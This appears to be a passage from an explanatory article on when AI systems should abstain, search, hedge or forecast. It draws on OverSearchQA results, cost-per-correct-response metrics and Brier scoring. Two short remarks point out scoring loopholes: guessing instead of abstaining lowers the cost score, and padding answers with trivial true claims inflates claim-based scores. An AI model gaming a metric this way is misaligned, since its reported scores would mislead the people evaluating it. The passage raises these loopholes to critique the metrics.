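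### The cost of extra searches

To measure wasted effort, Xie and colleagues calculate the cost of each correct response, counting correct abstentions as correct:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\text{output tokens} + 0.25 \times \text{input tokens} + 500 \times \text{searches}}{\text{correct responses}}$$

All quantities are totals over the test. If ten questions each take 100 output tokens, 800 input tokens and one search, the total cost is 8,000. If six responses are correct, the cost per correct response is about 1,333.

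Search doubled the average cost from 382 to 765. When o4-mini could make up to 19 searches, its answers stopped improving after about seven, but its abstention kept getting worse and its costs kept rising. A research agent based on o4-mini cost about 38,900 per correct response, 221 times as much as GPT-4o-mini without search.

Like accuracy, this measure counts both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as incorrect on an answerable question, so a model can get a better (lower) score by guessing instead of abstaining. The measure is useful for comparing costs but would be a poor training target.

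### Evidence that there is no answer

Whether a model abstains correctly depends heavily on what the search returns. Xie and colleagues sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated the question had none, for instance by contradicting its premise. Six models abstained correctly only 16 to 20% of the time when the results included documents of the first kind but none of the second, and 89 to 99% of the time in the reverse case.

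Such documents made up only 13 to 22% of what the searches returned for unanswerable questions. People seldom write, for example, that tigers don't lay eggs. The comparison also doesn't prove that the documents caused the abstentions, since a well-known false premise may be easier to recognise and more likely to have a page that corrects it. When the researchers added ten artificial documents of this kind for every question, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked them too low.

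Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Telling the six models that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, but lowered the share of right answers from 71.4% to 69.9%. It also cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter. Without search or this instruction, the same models averaged 52.5% and 59.8%, so combining the two improved results on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

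Earlier questions in a conversation also affect abstention. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain after a series of answerable questions, while a series of unanswerable ones had little effect or helped slightly. A user who has just received several good answers may therefore be more likely to get a made-up answer to the next question.

### Leaving out part of an answer

Most of this evidence comes from questions with one short answer, and Zong and colleagues leave longer responses to future work. A system shouldn't reply "I don't know" to a question about a hedge dispute just because it is unsure of one detail, the council's fee. Kalai and colleagues suggest their framework could count a response with any falsehood as an error, but add that the number of errors should also matter.

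Suppose an answer about the hedge contains ten factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. All ten have about a 60% chance of being right together, so a system with a 75% threshold for the whole answer would withhold it. If the threshold applies to each claim instead, all ten pass. With one point for each right claim and a three-point penalty for each wrong one, the answer scores 10 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 3) = 8 points on average. A claim that the council refunds the fee, held with 60% confidence, would lose 0.6 points on average, so the system should leave it out.

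If the system doesn't mention the fee, the reader may assume there isn't one. It would be better to say that the council may charge a fee and that the reader should ask whether it is refundable. Scoring by claims also has a loophole, because a model could gain points by adding dozens of true but trivial statements. The score would have to account for how much each claim matters to the reader.

Instead of abstaining, a system can also give a vaguer answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is less precise but more likely to be right. They propose that a model give the most useful response in which it is at least $t$ confident. A person who ran a harbour office in the 1950s was probably born between about 1885 and 1925, so a system could give that range and explain that it found no exact birth date.

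A confidence threshold is of little use for the parts of an open-ended answer that aren't factual. Suggestions for organising a desk, for example, can be unhelpful but not false. If the best suggestion depends on what the desk is for, the system can ask the user or give advice for the most likely uses. An estimate of accuracy also can't determine whether a system should take a side on the death penalty.

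### Forecasts

OverSearchQA treats questions about future events as unanswerable. Xie and colleagues give the example of who will be president of the United States in 2075, where the right response is that nobody knows. For nearer events, answering "I don't know" may withhold useful information, and a system can instead estimate how likely each outcome is. The forecasting organisation Metaculus runs contests in which bots make such estimates, and compares them with professional forecasters.

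A forecast needs a different kind of score, because it gives a probability instead of an answer. Suppose the favourite to win the 2030 World Cup has an 18% chance. Naming that team as the winner would fall far short of a 75% threshold. The Brier score instead charges the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the team wins and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 18% has an expected charge of

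$$0.18 \times (1 - 0.18)^2 + 0.82 \times 0.18^2 \approx 0.15$$

A forecast of 50% would receive a penalty of 0.25, and certainty that the team will win would receive 0.82. The system does best by stating its honest estimate. CalibraRL penalizes misplaced confidence using the same squared difference.

Forecasting tests have to use questions whose outcomes become known fairly soon, so they can't show whether a bot could make a useful forecast about the last election before 2075, whose winner may not have been born yet. A single outcome also can't show whether a forecast was good, since a team with an 18% chance will sometimes win. A user would need to see how often the system's earlier 18% forecasts came true.

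A World Cup forecast also depends on both lookup and generation. The system has to look up recent results, injuries and betting odds, and the model has to weigh them.
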